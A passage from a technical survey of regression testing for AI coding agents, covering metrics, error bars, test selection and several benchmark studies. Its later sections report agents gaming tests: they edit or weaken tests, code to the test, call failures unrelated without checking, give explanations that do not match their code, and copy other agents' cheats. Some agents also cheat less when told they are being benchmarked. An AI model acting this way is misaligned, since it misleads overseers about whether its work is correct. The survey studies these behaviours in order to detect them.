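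Precision compares the number of tests an agent fixes with the number it breaks, so it can be low even when most old tests still pass. In Task B, 95% of P2P tests still passed, but precision was only 23%. On a milestone with 17 F2P tests and 6,218 P2P tests, an agent that fixes all 17 and breaks 18 has a precision of about 50%, although it has broken only 0.3% of the old tests. The formula has no explicit weight like α, but it still weights regressions implicitly, and that weight depends on how many tests the developers happened to write.

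The score and the share of resolved milestones rank the agents differently:

| Agent | Score | Precision | Recall | Milestones resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands | 38.0% | 37.3% | 55.2% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 36.3% | 37.8% | 56.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI | 24.3% | 25.5% | 32.7% | 13.4% |

OpenHands, Claude Code and Gemini CLI are programs that give a model its tools. Gemini 3 Pro resolved the most milestones, but it implemented much less of the requested behaviour than Claude Opus 4.6 and had lower precision. Agents mostly resolved milestones that came early and had few dependencies, so the resolve rate is weak evidence about the rest of the work. These models are older than the ones Xu and colleagues tested, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest.

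Agents scored above 80% when Deng and colleagues gave them each milestone separately, on a correct copy of the code. When agents had to build on their own work, the best score was 38%. The resolve rate also fell sharply after the first few milestones, but that drop alone could have meant that the agents were getting worse at writing new features.

Recall and precision show that this was not the main problem. Cumulative recall kept rising almost linearly, so the agents continued to implement new features. Cumulative precision levelled off early for every model because regressions built up faster than the agents repaired them. Part of this effect is repeated counting, since one early mistake can make tests fail at many later milestones. But an unrepaired regression also causes repeated problems in a real project, because everyone who works on the code afterwards has to deal with it.

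### How uncertain a regression rate is

A regression rate comes from a limited number of tasks, so it needs a margin of error. *evalci* (2026) presents a software library for calculating such margins and notes that language-model evaluations have mostly lacked them. For regressions, the usual calculation can be badly wrong because tests within a task tend to fail together. If a patch breaks an import, every test that needs it fails, so 300 failures can come from one mistake.

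Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to correct for this with clustered standard errors. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if the researchers drew a new sample. Applied to regressions, each task is a cluster of tests. Let s be 1 for a broken test and 0 for a test that still passes, let s̄ be the overall regression rate, and let n be the number of tests. Then

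SE(clustered) = √[ SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) ]

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different tests that belong to the same task. If tests break independently, the sum is close to zero and the correction disappears. If the tests in a task always pass or fail together, the whole task counts as one observation.

A few tasks can greatly raise the overall share of pass-to-pass (P2P) tests that break. In the baseline run of *TDAD*, 562 of 9,245 P2P tests broke, a rate of 6.1%. Two tasks from the astronomy library Astropy account for 402 of these, because the agent's patches broke all 322 P2P tests in one and all 80 in the other. Without those two tasks, the rate would be 1.8%.

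Treating the 9,245 tests as independent gives a standard error of 0.25 percentage points. With clustering, those two tasks alone raise it to at least 3.4 points, about 14 times as much. The 95% margin, roughly two standard errors either way, is then larger than the rate itself. (The examples in Miller, which come from reading and mathematics tests, show increases of up to three times.)

The task-level rate avoids this problem because each patch counts once. Its standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the rate and n is now the number of patches. With 26 harmful patches out of 86, the rate is 30% with a standard error of 5 points. The difference between this rate and the 34% for the agent with the test map could easily be due to chance.

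Researchers can compare two agents more precisely by running both on the same tasks and analysing the difference task by task. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √[ SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation ]

If two agents attempt the same tasks, each has a standard error of 5 points, and their results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 5 points. It would be 7.1 if they attempted separate tasks. The correlation is usually positive because agents tend to fail the same tasks. Running each agent several times per task also reduces the standard error, but the researchers should average the runs for each task before calculating it, because repeated attempts at one task don't count as independent tasks.

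A result of zero regressions needs a different calculation, since the usual formula gives a standard error of zero. Suppose the true task-level rate is p. The probability that n independent patches all break nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an agent causes no regressions in n patches, the 95% upper bound on its regression rate is about 3/n, or 3% for 100 patches. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial has had a particular side effect. The approximation works well for samples above 30. In a smaller *TDAD* run, a baseline agent produced ten non-empty patches and broke no pass-to-pass (P2P) tests. The exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so this result doesn't show that the agent is safe.

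Here too, n has to be the number of patches. For ten patches with 50 P2P tests each, an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6%, would be correct only if the tests failed independently.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, adds that readers of a report of zero events should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For patches, the thoroughness of the search depends on the P2P set. Zero regressions on nine old tests is much weaker evidence than zero on the full suite, even for the same number of patches.

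The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If an agent has submitted 300 patches without a regression, the upper bound is 1%. But if only 30 of those patches changed the payment code, the upper bound for that code is 10%.

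## Choosing which tests to run and letting the agent run them

Running the full test suite offers the best chance of catching a regression, but it can take hours on a large project, and an agent may edit the code many times before it submits a patch. Programmers therefore often run only some of the old tests after a change, which is called regression test selection. These methods are older than AI agents but also work on their patches. A newer question is what happens when the agent runs the tests itself, while it can still correct its work.

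### Everything, the nearest tests or the dependent ones

The simplest policy is to run every test. This needs no analysis and misses nothing the suite can detect, but most of the effort is wasted. *Names Are All You Need* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2026) cites a measurement of 13,961 sets of changes to open-source projects, in which only about 8% to 17% of the tests were relevant to a typical change.

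A faster policy is to run only the tests nearest to the change. For `parse_price`, that means `tests/test_prices.py`, where the "12,50" test would expose the fault in the agent's patch. But this policy, like SWE-bench's P2P sets, leaves out `tests/test_import.py`, which covers importing supplier price lists.

The remaining option is to follow dependencies. The import code calls `parse_price`, so a change to it could affect the import tests, and a selection tool should include them. The tool can leave out the tests for the shop's login page, which don't run the changed code.

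Tools trace these dependencies at different levels of detail. A file-level tool selects every test that imports a changed file, directly or through other files. In Python this can select many tests, because importing a module also runs the set-up files of the packages that contain it, and those often import much of the project. A function-level tool works out which functions call which. This is hard in Python because the method a line calls may depend on values that exist only when the program runs. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which a leading function-level tool failed on 11 of 50 real projects and found only 49% of the observed calls in the rest. A coverage-based tool records which code each test runs, rather than inferring it, and selects the tests that ran the code the patch changes.

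Wang and colleagues built a tool that selects tests by matching names instead. It assumes that any use of a name could refer to every function, class or shared variable with that name. Starting from the names in a test file, it collects all the code they could refer to, then repeats this with the names in that code. If the collected code includes anything the patch changed, the tool selects the test file. Common names would soon connect almost everything, so the tool also uses records of earlier runs to discard unlikely links.

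They compared it with two file-level tools on 500 commits from ten Python projects. Their tool skipped 70% of the test files on average, and for 99.6% of the commits it included every affected file, meaning every test file that runs changed code. One file-level tool, BabelRTS, skipped about 28% and left out at least one affected file in 117 of the 500 commits. The other left out affected files less often but skipped only about 7%. Leaving out an affected file doesn't always mean missing a failure, since a test can run changed code and still pass.

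### What makes a selection safe

*A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) defines a selection method as safe if it picks every test in the old suite that can expose a fault in the changed program. A safe selection still misses any fault that the full suite misses. If no test in the suite covers decimal commas, for example, both will miss the regression in `parse_price`.

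Their own method compares the old and new versions of a procedure as graphs, with a node for each statement and an edge to each statement that could come next. A record from an earlier run lists the tests that took each edge. The method follows both graphs from the start for as long as the statements match. Wherever they differ, it selects every test that took the edge leading there.

The agent's version of `parse_price` starts by deleting any commas from its input. Because the two versions differ at the first step, the method selects every test that calls the function. That includes the import test and also the test on "4.99", which the change can't break because "4.99" has no comma. A safe method may select extra tests like this one, as long as it doesn't miss any that the change could break. If the agent had edited only the branch that handles commas, the method could have left out the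 "4.99" test.

To prove that their method is safe, Rothermel and Harrold assume that the suite contains no obsolete tests and that every test passed on the old version. A grader's P2P set meets both conditions to the extent that its labels are correct.

Rothermel and Harrold cite an earlier result by Leung and White that selection saves money only if choosing the tests costs less than running the ones it leaves out. The tool by Wang and colleagues skipped 70% of the test files but cut total testing time by only 46%, presumably because the analysis takes time and the skipped files aren't always the slow ones. Selection is hardly worth setting up for a suite that finishes in 20 seconds. If the suite is slow, Rothermel and Harrold suggest gathering the records in advance, when nobody is waiting for the tests. With an agent, the obvious time to gather them is before its first edit.

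At very large companies, a safe selection, which includes every test a change might affect, may still be too many tests to run. Facebook had this problem, so its engineers trained a model on past test results to choose a subset for each change. The system halved the infrastructure cost of testing changes and still reported more than 95% of individual test failures and more than 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and one of them is enough to expose it.

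This method is not safe in Rothermel and Harrold's sense, but the loss is small and Facebook could measure it. A grader who used such a selection would get almost the same task-level regression rate as with all the tests, but a slightly low test-level rate. The result may not carry over to other projects. At Google, close to half of the faulty changes broke only one test target, so a selection that omitted that target would miss the fault. A model trained on people's mistakes may also be worse at predicting an agent's.

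### Giving the results to the agent

A grader can use tests after submission to identify a bad patch, but running the same tests before submission lets the agent repair it. There are several ways to run them early, and they differ in who chooses the tests.

*PerfAgent* (2026), a system for making programs run faster, gives the job of testing to a separate controller instead of the agent. After each round of edits, the controller selects tests with a coverage tool, runs them and returns any failures to the agent. It ran 66–99% fewer tests than the full suite on one benchmark and 47–98% fewer on another. The final patches were also correct more often than when the agent decided how to test its own work.

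*TDAD*, from March 2026, instead gives the agent a map of which tests to check and leaves the agent to run them. Its program reads a Python project without running it and records the project's files, functions, classes and tests. It then links each test to the code it probably checks, mainly by file name, so that `test_prices.py` goes with `prices.py`. It also records which functions call each other, which files import each other and which classes extend others.

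When a file changes, the program scores each test by its closest link to the change:

score = 0.7 × weight + 0.3 × confidence

The weight depends on the kind of link, and the confidence on how far the researchers trust it. They chose the starting values by judgement and refined them later. The formula gives these scores:

| Link between the test and the changed code | Weight | Confidence | Score |
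|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it directly | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Depends on the changed file | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Reaches it through one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Imports the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

By default, the program lists at most 50 tests. That limit alone means the selection isn't safe, and the program also can't detect links that arise only at run time. It should still find both test files for `parse_price`, reaching the import tests through their calls to the function.

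The agent receives the map as a text file that it can search. A 20-line instruction sheet tells it to fix the bug, look up the related tests, run them and repair any failures.

### The experiment on 100 tasks

The researchers tested the map on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The model was Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model that they compressed further to run on consumer hardware, and it had up to 15 minutes per task. They compared three conditions:

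- the default prompt
- the default prompt with general instructions for test-driven development, which means writing a test first and then the code to pass it
- test-driven development with the instruction sheet and the map

| | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution rate | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Non-empty patches | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| P2P tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
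| P2P tests broken | 562 | 799 | 155 |
| Test-level regression rate | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Patches that broke something | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Patches that broke every P2P test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The researchers' main claim is that the map reduced the test-level regression rate by 70%. They also conclude that test-first instructions do harm without a map. They suggest that the long instructions took up space the small model needed for the code and led it to attempt larger fixes without information about which tests were at risk.

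Both conclusions depend on very few tasks. The researchers list five with severe regressions. Two of these, astropy-13977 and astropy-8872, account for most of the failures in the default condition. The next table shows the test-level regression rate in each condition without those two, and then without all five.

| Tasks included | Default | Test-first | Test-first with map |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
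| Without the two Astropy tasks | 1.81% | 9.36% | 1.74% |
| Without all five listed tasks | 1.84% | 1.59% | 1.74% |

The map's advantage over the default prompt almost disappears without the two Astropy tasks. Without the other three tasks, all from Django, the harm from test-first instructions also disappears, and that condition has the lowest rate of the three conditions.

It would be unfair to drop these tasks if the map had prevented the damage in them, so they deserve a closer look.

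For astropy-8872, the default and test-first patches each failed all 80 P2P tests, while the agent with the map submitted no patch. The test setup, rather than the patches, may be at fault. Chen, Ma and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Final Code*, examined the test logs of eight earlier agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that all eight had failed this task because the test framework could not collect the tests. SWE-bench's maintainers confirmed the problem and were still working on it when the study went to press. The harness normally counts missing tests as failures, so any patch would then fail all 80. The maintainers may have repaired the task before the map experiment, but this known fault is a more likely explanation than two different patches each breaking every test.

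The other Astropy task is better evidence for the map, since the agent submitted a patch in all three conditions. It broke all 322 P2P tests with the default prompt and 12 with the map. But it broke only four with the test-first instructions alone, so the agent didn't need the map to avoid breaking most of the tests. With one attempt per condition, these differences could easily be luck.

In the three Django tasks, the test-first patches together broke all 603 P2P tests. The agent with the map submitted no patch for any of the three. The agent with the default prompt submitted a patch for only one, which broke four of 352 tests.

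The agent with the map therefore attempted only one of the five worst tasks. The researchers interpret its empty patches as caution when the map showed a high risk. But the agent produced 25 empty patches in the test-first condition, which had no map, and 26 with the map. A more likely cause is something the two conditions share, perhaps the longer procedure and the 15-minute limit.

Oddly, the total for each condition also includes exactly one patch that broke every P2P test in a task outside the list of five. The published tables don't identify these tasks, but they could all be the same one. One candidate is astropy-8707, where Chen and colleagues found that the tests could not be set up for any of the eight agents.

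The number of harmful patches hardly changed, at 26, 25 and 25 out of 100 tasks. It should have fallen if the agent was using the map to find and repair regressions in ordinary tasks. The experiment provides no good evidence that the map prevents regressions or that test-first instructions cause them. It also doesn't rule out a modest benefit, because 100 tasks with one attempt each are too few to detect one.

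The researchers also don't make clear what the agent received in the third condition. They describe the 20-line sheet and the searchable text file as part of it, but elsewhere say both came from tuning with a different model.

A small trial by a Thoughtworks technologist, *TDD inside the agent loop*, also found no clear effect of test-first instructions on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote several small programs with and without the instructions, and Claude Opus 4.8 compared the results without knowing which was which. It ranked the programs written without the instructions slightly higher overall. The test-first sessions used about three to eight times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), although many of these were repeats of earlier text, which cost less. All the programs were new, so the trial didn't test whether the instructions protect existing behaviour. The author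 still recommends good regression tests, because a failure prompts the agent to check what it may have broken.

### Can a patch fix the issue and still break something?

*TDAD* also reports that no patch in any condition both resolved its issue and caused a regression. It concludes that correct fixes and regressions are mostly separate outcomes for this model, so a tool that blocks harmful patches would block few good ones.

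The zero overlap is a finding only if "resolved" means passing the F2P tests alone, as the researchers define it. But they graded the patches with the SWE-bench harness, which counts a patch as resolved only if it passes the P2P tests too. If they used that stricter criterion, the overlap had to be zero, whatever the patches did.

They probably did use the harness's result. Among Claude 2's patches that passed all F2P tests, 19% also broke a P2P test. At that rate, about 17 of the 91 resolved patches across the three conditions should have broken one too. The model and tasks differ, so the true number could be well below 17, but zero would be surprising. If they used the harness's result, the resolution rates above already exclude patches that fixed the issue but broke something else, and the published figures don't show how many there were.

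### The smaller second experiment

A second experiment used 25 tasks, another small model (Qwen3.5-35B-A3B) and a different agent program. With the map, the agent resolved eight tasks instead of six and submitted 17 patches instead of ten. The agent broke no P2P tests with or without the map, so this experiment can't show whether the map reduces regressions.

The gain in resolved tasks is also weak evidence. With the map, the agent resolved four tasks it had failed without it, and failed two it had resolved. If the map made no difference and each of these six changes was as likely to be a gain as a loss, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time. The researchers attribute the two losses to randomness in the model, but randomness could also explain some of the gains. They also report that the share of submitted patches that resolved the issue rose slightly, from 6 of 10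 to 8 of 13. Elsewhere they count 17 submitted patches with the map instead of 13, and by that count the share would have fallen from 60% to 47%.

Before this experiment, they had a coding agent improve the tool over 15 rounds. The agent kept four changes, the most useful of which cut the instruction sheet from 107 lines to 20. They report that the resolution rate rose from 12% to 60% over those rounds. However, each rate probably comes from a different set of tasks, because the rounds used ten tasks and 12% isn't a possible result on ten.

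The researchers acknowledge that larger models may respond differently to both the map and the test-first instructions. A model with a larger context window is hurt less by a long prompt, and it may be able to find the relevant tests without a map.

### Which old tests agents choose

Without a map or a controller, the agent has to find the relevant tests itself. Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026) studied how often five agents found them on SWE-bench Verified in *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*. They counted a test file as relevant if it contained pass-to-pass tests from the benchmark, and checked whether the agent had run it.

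The results mostly reflect the agents' designs. AutoCodeRover ran relevant tests in every case, because it runs the whole suite by default. Agentless, which has a language model filter the old tests, ran relevant ones in 45% of cases. MASAI ran old tests in more than 85% of tasks, but relevant ones in only 4% of cases. It has no separate step for regression tests and runs them together with the test that reproduces the bug. SWE-agent and OpenHands, which let the model decide what to do next, ran old tests less often than the agents with a fixed procedure.

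These figures may make the agents look worse than they were. Running the import tests after changing `parse_price` would be a good choice, but Ceka and colleagues would count those tests as irrelevant because SWE-bench's P2P set would not include them. The agents used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, models from 2024.

Ceka and colleagues found that agents resolved more tasks when they ran at least one relevant test file. This doesn't prove the tests helped, because an agent that understands an issue well is more likely both to find the right tests and to write the right fix. The researchers also recorded only whether the agent ran the tests, not whether its patch passed them.

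Tests an agent writes for itself can mislead in another way. Between 17% and 26% of SWE-agent's patches passed the agent's own test for the bug but failed the official tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure for reproducing the bug, the figure was 4–5%.

### How agents interpret a pass or a failure

*FeatureArc* (October 2026) provides newer evidence on how agents use test results. It gave ten agents 73 features to build in two to ten stages each, 263 stages in all. Each agent built on its own earlier code in a single session. Hidden F2P and P2P tests checked every stage, but the agent never learned the results.

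Stages that ended with a passing test run passed the hidden F2P tests only slightly more often than stages in general (52.7% against 50.4%). A failing run was not very informative either, since 45.2% of the stages that ended with one still passed the hidden F2P tests. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best agent in the study, the two figures were almost identical, at 68.6% and 68.1%.

Easy stages could distort this comparison, but the gap stayed small when agents were compared on the same stage of the same task, at 52.9% after a passing run and 47.9% after a failing one. These figures concern the newly requested behaviour, so they don't show how well running the old tests predicts regressions.

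One reason for the poor prediction is that agents misunderstood what they had to build and wrote tests with the same misunderstanding. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent had tested every requirement and passed its own tests, but failed the hidden ones. In 34 of them, the specification stated the first expectation that the agent's code failed to meet. In another 12, the specification implied it, and in the remaining 14, the code the agent started with implied it.

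Earlier mistakes made the agents' tests even less reliable. After a failed stage, only 24.5% of the stages that ended with a passing test run also passed the hidden F2P tests. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. The agents rarely tested work from earlier stages, which a regression check would have covered.

Defects left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of failed later stages, and most later failures did not come from breaking something that had worked. The agent broke older behaviour in 3.3% of the runs where the whole feature worked at the end, while 11.1% of all runs failed the final pass-to-pass suite.

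When a stage ended with one of the agent's own tests failing, the agent usually declared the failure unrelated or pre-existing (321 of 367 stages, or 87.5%). It had run the same test on the code it started the stage with, the simplest way to check this, in only 23 of those 321 stages. Three language models classified the agents' behaviour, and one of the researchers, who checked the evidence for such dismissals, agreed with them in 41 of 44 cases.

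Many of the dismissals may have been correct, since many of these stages passed the hidden tests, but the agents seldom had the evidence to know. In *First run the tests*, Willison recommends starting every session on an existing project by telling the agent to run the tests. He says this teaches the agent how to run them, gives it an idea of the project's size and makes it more likely to test its own changes. The first run also shows which tests were failing before the agent changed anything, so a later claim that a failure is old takes seconds to check.

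In a long session, that list should come from the code as it was before the agent's first edit. If a test is already failing at the start of the fifth stage, the agent may have broken it in the second.

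## Keeping the check sound when the agent can edit tests

When an agent finds that an old test fails, it can either fix its code or edit the test until it passes, and the suite's results look the same either way. Regression testing assumes that the tests stay fixed while the code changes, so that a new failure points to the code, but an agent that can write to the whole repository can change both.

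### Why an agent might change the tests

Companies often train coding agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. For programming tasks, the reward often depends on passing tests. If weakening a test is easier than fixing the bug and earns the same reward, training will favour weakening the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines it as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

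In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on programming problems and deliberately rewarded them for passing a "leaky" evaluator, one that certain cheats can fool. A strict evaluator judged the same submissions but did not affect the reward. If a model's pass rate rises under the leaky evaluator but not under the strict one, the model has learned to cheat.

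Test tampering means changing tests, or the way they run, so that they pass even if the code is wrong. An agent can remove a test, skip it, loosen what it checks or replace the expected result. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, separates such edits from changes to the harness or the environment, which can alter how results are reported. It also lists coding to the test, where the agent leaves the tests alone but tailors its code to the inputs they use. An agent working on `parse_price` could handle "12,50" as a special case and still turn "8,75" into 875.

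*Truthgate* (2026) points out that benchmarks such as SWE-bench run their tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, which a cheating agent controls. SWE-bench is partly protected because its harness puts the developers' test files in place before running them, but a team that runs the suite as the agent left it has no such protection.

### Tasks that only a cheating agent can pass

On an ordinary task, a pass doesn't show whether the agent fixed the bug or got around the test. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task description. It instructs agents to follow the description, to stop and explain if a test is wrong, and not to modify the tests. An agent can't pass without breaking these instructions, so the share of tasks it passes is its cheating rate.

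Each task comes in two versions. The one-off version changes the expected result of a single test, as if the shop's suite required "4.99" to come out as 5.99. The conflicting version keeps the original check and adds another that requires a different result for the same input. A language model wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any changed test that the reference fix or an empty patch could pass, which left 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified in each version. They made another 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming problems. Agents could submit up to ten times and learned after each attempt which tests had failed.

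GPT-5, the strongest of the eight models at programming, cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The models had no tools in the LiveCodeBench runs and couldn't edit the test file, which may explain part of the difference.

When the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, they edited the tests more than 79% of the time. GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four cheating methods that the researchers identified, three of which leave the test files untouched.

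A high cheating rate means a model often broke the rules, but it may not have done damage. In one scikit-learn task, the altered test required a copied model to hold a different class object from the original. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the check and added a comment explaining why Python would use the same object. It ignored an explicit instruction, but its version of the test was correct. A rule that only checks whether a test file has changed can't distinguish this edit from a harmful one.

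Stricter instructions made a large difference on the simpler problems. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strictest one. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt reduced it only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents flag a task for a human and stop worked better there. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Any team can do the same by telling its agent to report a test it thinks is wrong and leave it unchanged.

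Zhong and colleagues also used two Claude models to detect cheating from records of the agents' work. The models caught 86–89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one case they missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had followed the altered test and described the result as "backward compatibility". The researchers could not tell whether Opus 4.1 had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

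### How often newer models cheat

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones generally seem to cheat less on comparable tasks. Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45.0%, and on 37.5% when the prompt discouraged it.

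Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one model with two levels of safeguards, reported that the model cheats in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. It also reported that the model uses answers leaked into its coding environment without telling the user, though much less often than Claude Opus 5 does.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early figures for two models released since then. The benchmark consists of honeypots, tasks that offer the agent a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. Changing tests is not the only shortcut counted, and the evaluator, peralice, calls the results very tentative because the work took only a couple of days.

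The same post suggests that such rates may understate cheating in ordinary work. When peralice added a sentence to one honeypot saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Models also think about grading without such a hint. Anthropic found that early in reinforcement learning, most of Mythos 5.1's longer coding sessions included reasoning about a grader that the prompt hadn't mentioned, although it believes most of this reasoning did not lead to cheating.

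An agent's own account of its work isn't a reliable check either. When peralice first read the Fable 5.2 runs that the benchmark had marked as cheating, the grader seemed to be at fault because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the numbers in the explanations differed from those in the code, and that the difference mattered. Running the old tests doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

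### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work on code that other agents have written, and Vaid tested whether they copy one another's cheating. The study's 17 preregistered experiments use LiveCodeBench problems from *ImpossibleBench*, and most of the agents ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. When working alone, 7% of these agents cheated.

In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code submissions, which labeled each one that passed the visible tests as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even in the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and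 without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68. It therefore seems unwise to tell an agent that passing the tests is enough.

Rejecting a cheat afterwards only partly stopped other agents from copying it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. The cheats still showed them code that passed, and no honest solution could pass.

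Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. When an unlabelled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings. Once the record had labelled a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

The effect has limits. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a short programming problem with one faulty test. Nobody yet knows how often a first cheat appears in a real shared codebase.

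Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs, never copied it, and reported the faulty test every time. If the runs were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its cheating rate at about 3.6%. But the runs covered only 14 problems, six times each, so the bound could be as high as 19%. The same model cheated in about 30% of peralice's honeypot runs, so its good record on one kind of task did not hold on another. Vaid also notes that Hu and colleagues found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

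If a patch with a weakened test gets into the shared repository, every later agent can read it as part of the record of accepted work. Vaid recommends calling a submission accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure any warning reaches the other agents before then.

### Why a ban on test edits is not enough

Some requests make an old test wrong, which complicates the simplest precaution, forbidding agents to edit tests. Suppose again that the shop's suite has a test that expects `parse_price("1,299")` to raise an error. Every correct patch fails that test, so somebody has to update it, most obviously the agent that made the change.

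Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, studied how well agents do this. They collected 314 changes from ten open-source Java projects in which the developers had edited code and tests together. The agents received the new code with the old tests and had to bring the tests up to date. The researchers divided the developers' test updates into three types:

- Breaking tests fail on the new code.
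- Stale tests still pass but no longer properly check the behaviour that changed.
- Missing tests are those the developers had to add for new behaviour.

A change to jsoup, a library for reading web pages, altered where it puts line breaks when it prints a page. Three existing tests failed because they checked for the old layout. A fourth, `unwrap`, removes line breaks before comparing the text, so it passed and could not detect the change. The developers rewrote `unwrap` to compare the text with its line breaks and added a test for the layout.

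Shang and colleagues examined how three agents handled this change. All three repaired the failing tests, and none touched `unwrap`. Codex CLI found two of the three failures only when it ran the full suite, because those tests were in another package.

The overall results show the same pattern. The researchers scored how well the agents' choice of tests matched the developers', using the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across seven combinations of model and agent program, the average score was 59.9% for breaking tests, 52.9% for missing tests and 35.8% for stale ones. The researchers describe the agents' method as an "execute-fail-fix" loop, which gives an agent no reason to look at a stale test because stale tests never fail. The models date from early 2026 or before, but the seven overall scores were within four points of one another, which suggests that a slightly better model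 would not have solved the problem.

The agents also edited tests that the developers had left alone. Where the developers changed a single test, the agents changed 3.6 on average, and only 13.6% of their edits matched the developers'. Each extra edit could weaken a test that still worked, and a reviewer has to read them all. Some extra edits may still be valid, since there can be several good ways to update a test suite.

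### Comparing old and new tests on old and new code

A team can let an agent edit tests and still catch most harmful edits if it keeps the old versions. It then has two versions of the code and two versions of the tests, which makes four combinations:

1. Before the agent starts, save the tests, with the data files and settings they use, somewhere the agent can't change them.
2. Run the old tests on the old code.
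3. After the agent finishes, run the old tests on the new code.
4. Run the agent's version of the tests on the old code.
5. Run the agent's version of the tests on the new code.
6. Compare the four results for each test that the agent edited.

This takes little extra work. Steps 2 and 3 are the usual pass-to-pass check, and the agent has often done step 5 itself. Step 4 is new, but it only needs the test files the agent changed.

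Suppose the agent that deletes every comma in `parse_price` notices that the decimal-comma test now fails. It rewrites the test so that "12,50" should come out as 1250. The four results for this test are:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old test, expects 12.5 | passes | fails |
| Agent's test, expects 1250 | fails | passes |

The agent's final test run shows only the bottom right cell, where the agent's test passes on the new code. The top right cell exposes the changed behaviour, because the old test fails on the new code. The bottom left cell shows that the agent changed what the test checks, because its version requires a result that the shop's code never gave before.

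For an edited test that passed at the start and passes at the end, the other two cells can combine in four ways:

| Old test on new code | Agent's test on old code | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | The agent reworded the test, or weakened a check that its patch does not break |
| passes | fails | The agent added a requirement, and the old one still holds |
| fails | passes | The agent loosened the test so that it accepts both the old and the new behaviour |
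| fails | fails | The agent changed the behaviour and changed the test to match |

The second row is usually a good sign. It would appear if the agent added a check for "1,299" to the existing test on "4.99". The third row is a strong warning. It would appear if the agent rewrote the decimal-comma test to check only that the result is a number, which both 12.5 and 1250 would pass. Occasionally the change is harmless, for instance if the old test required the exact wording of an error message when that wording didn't matter.

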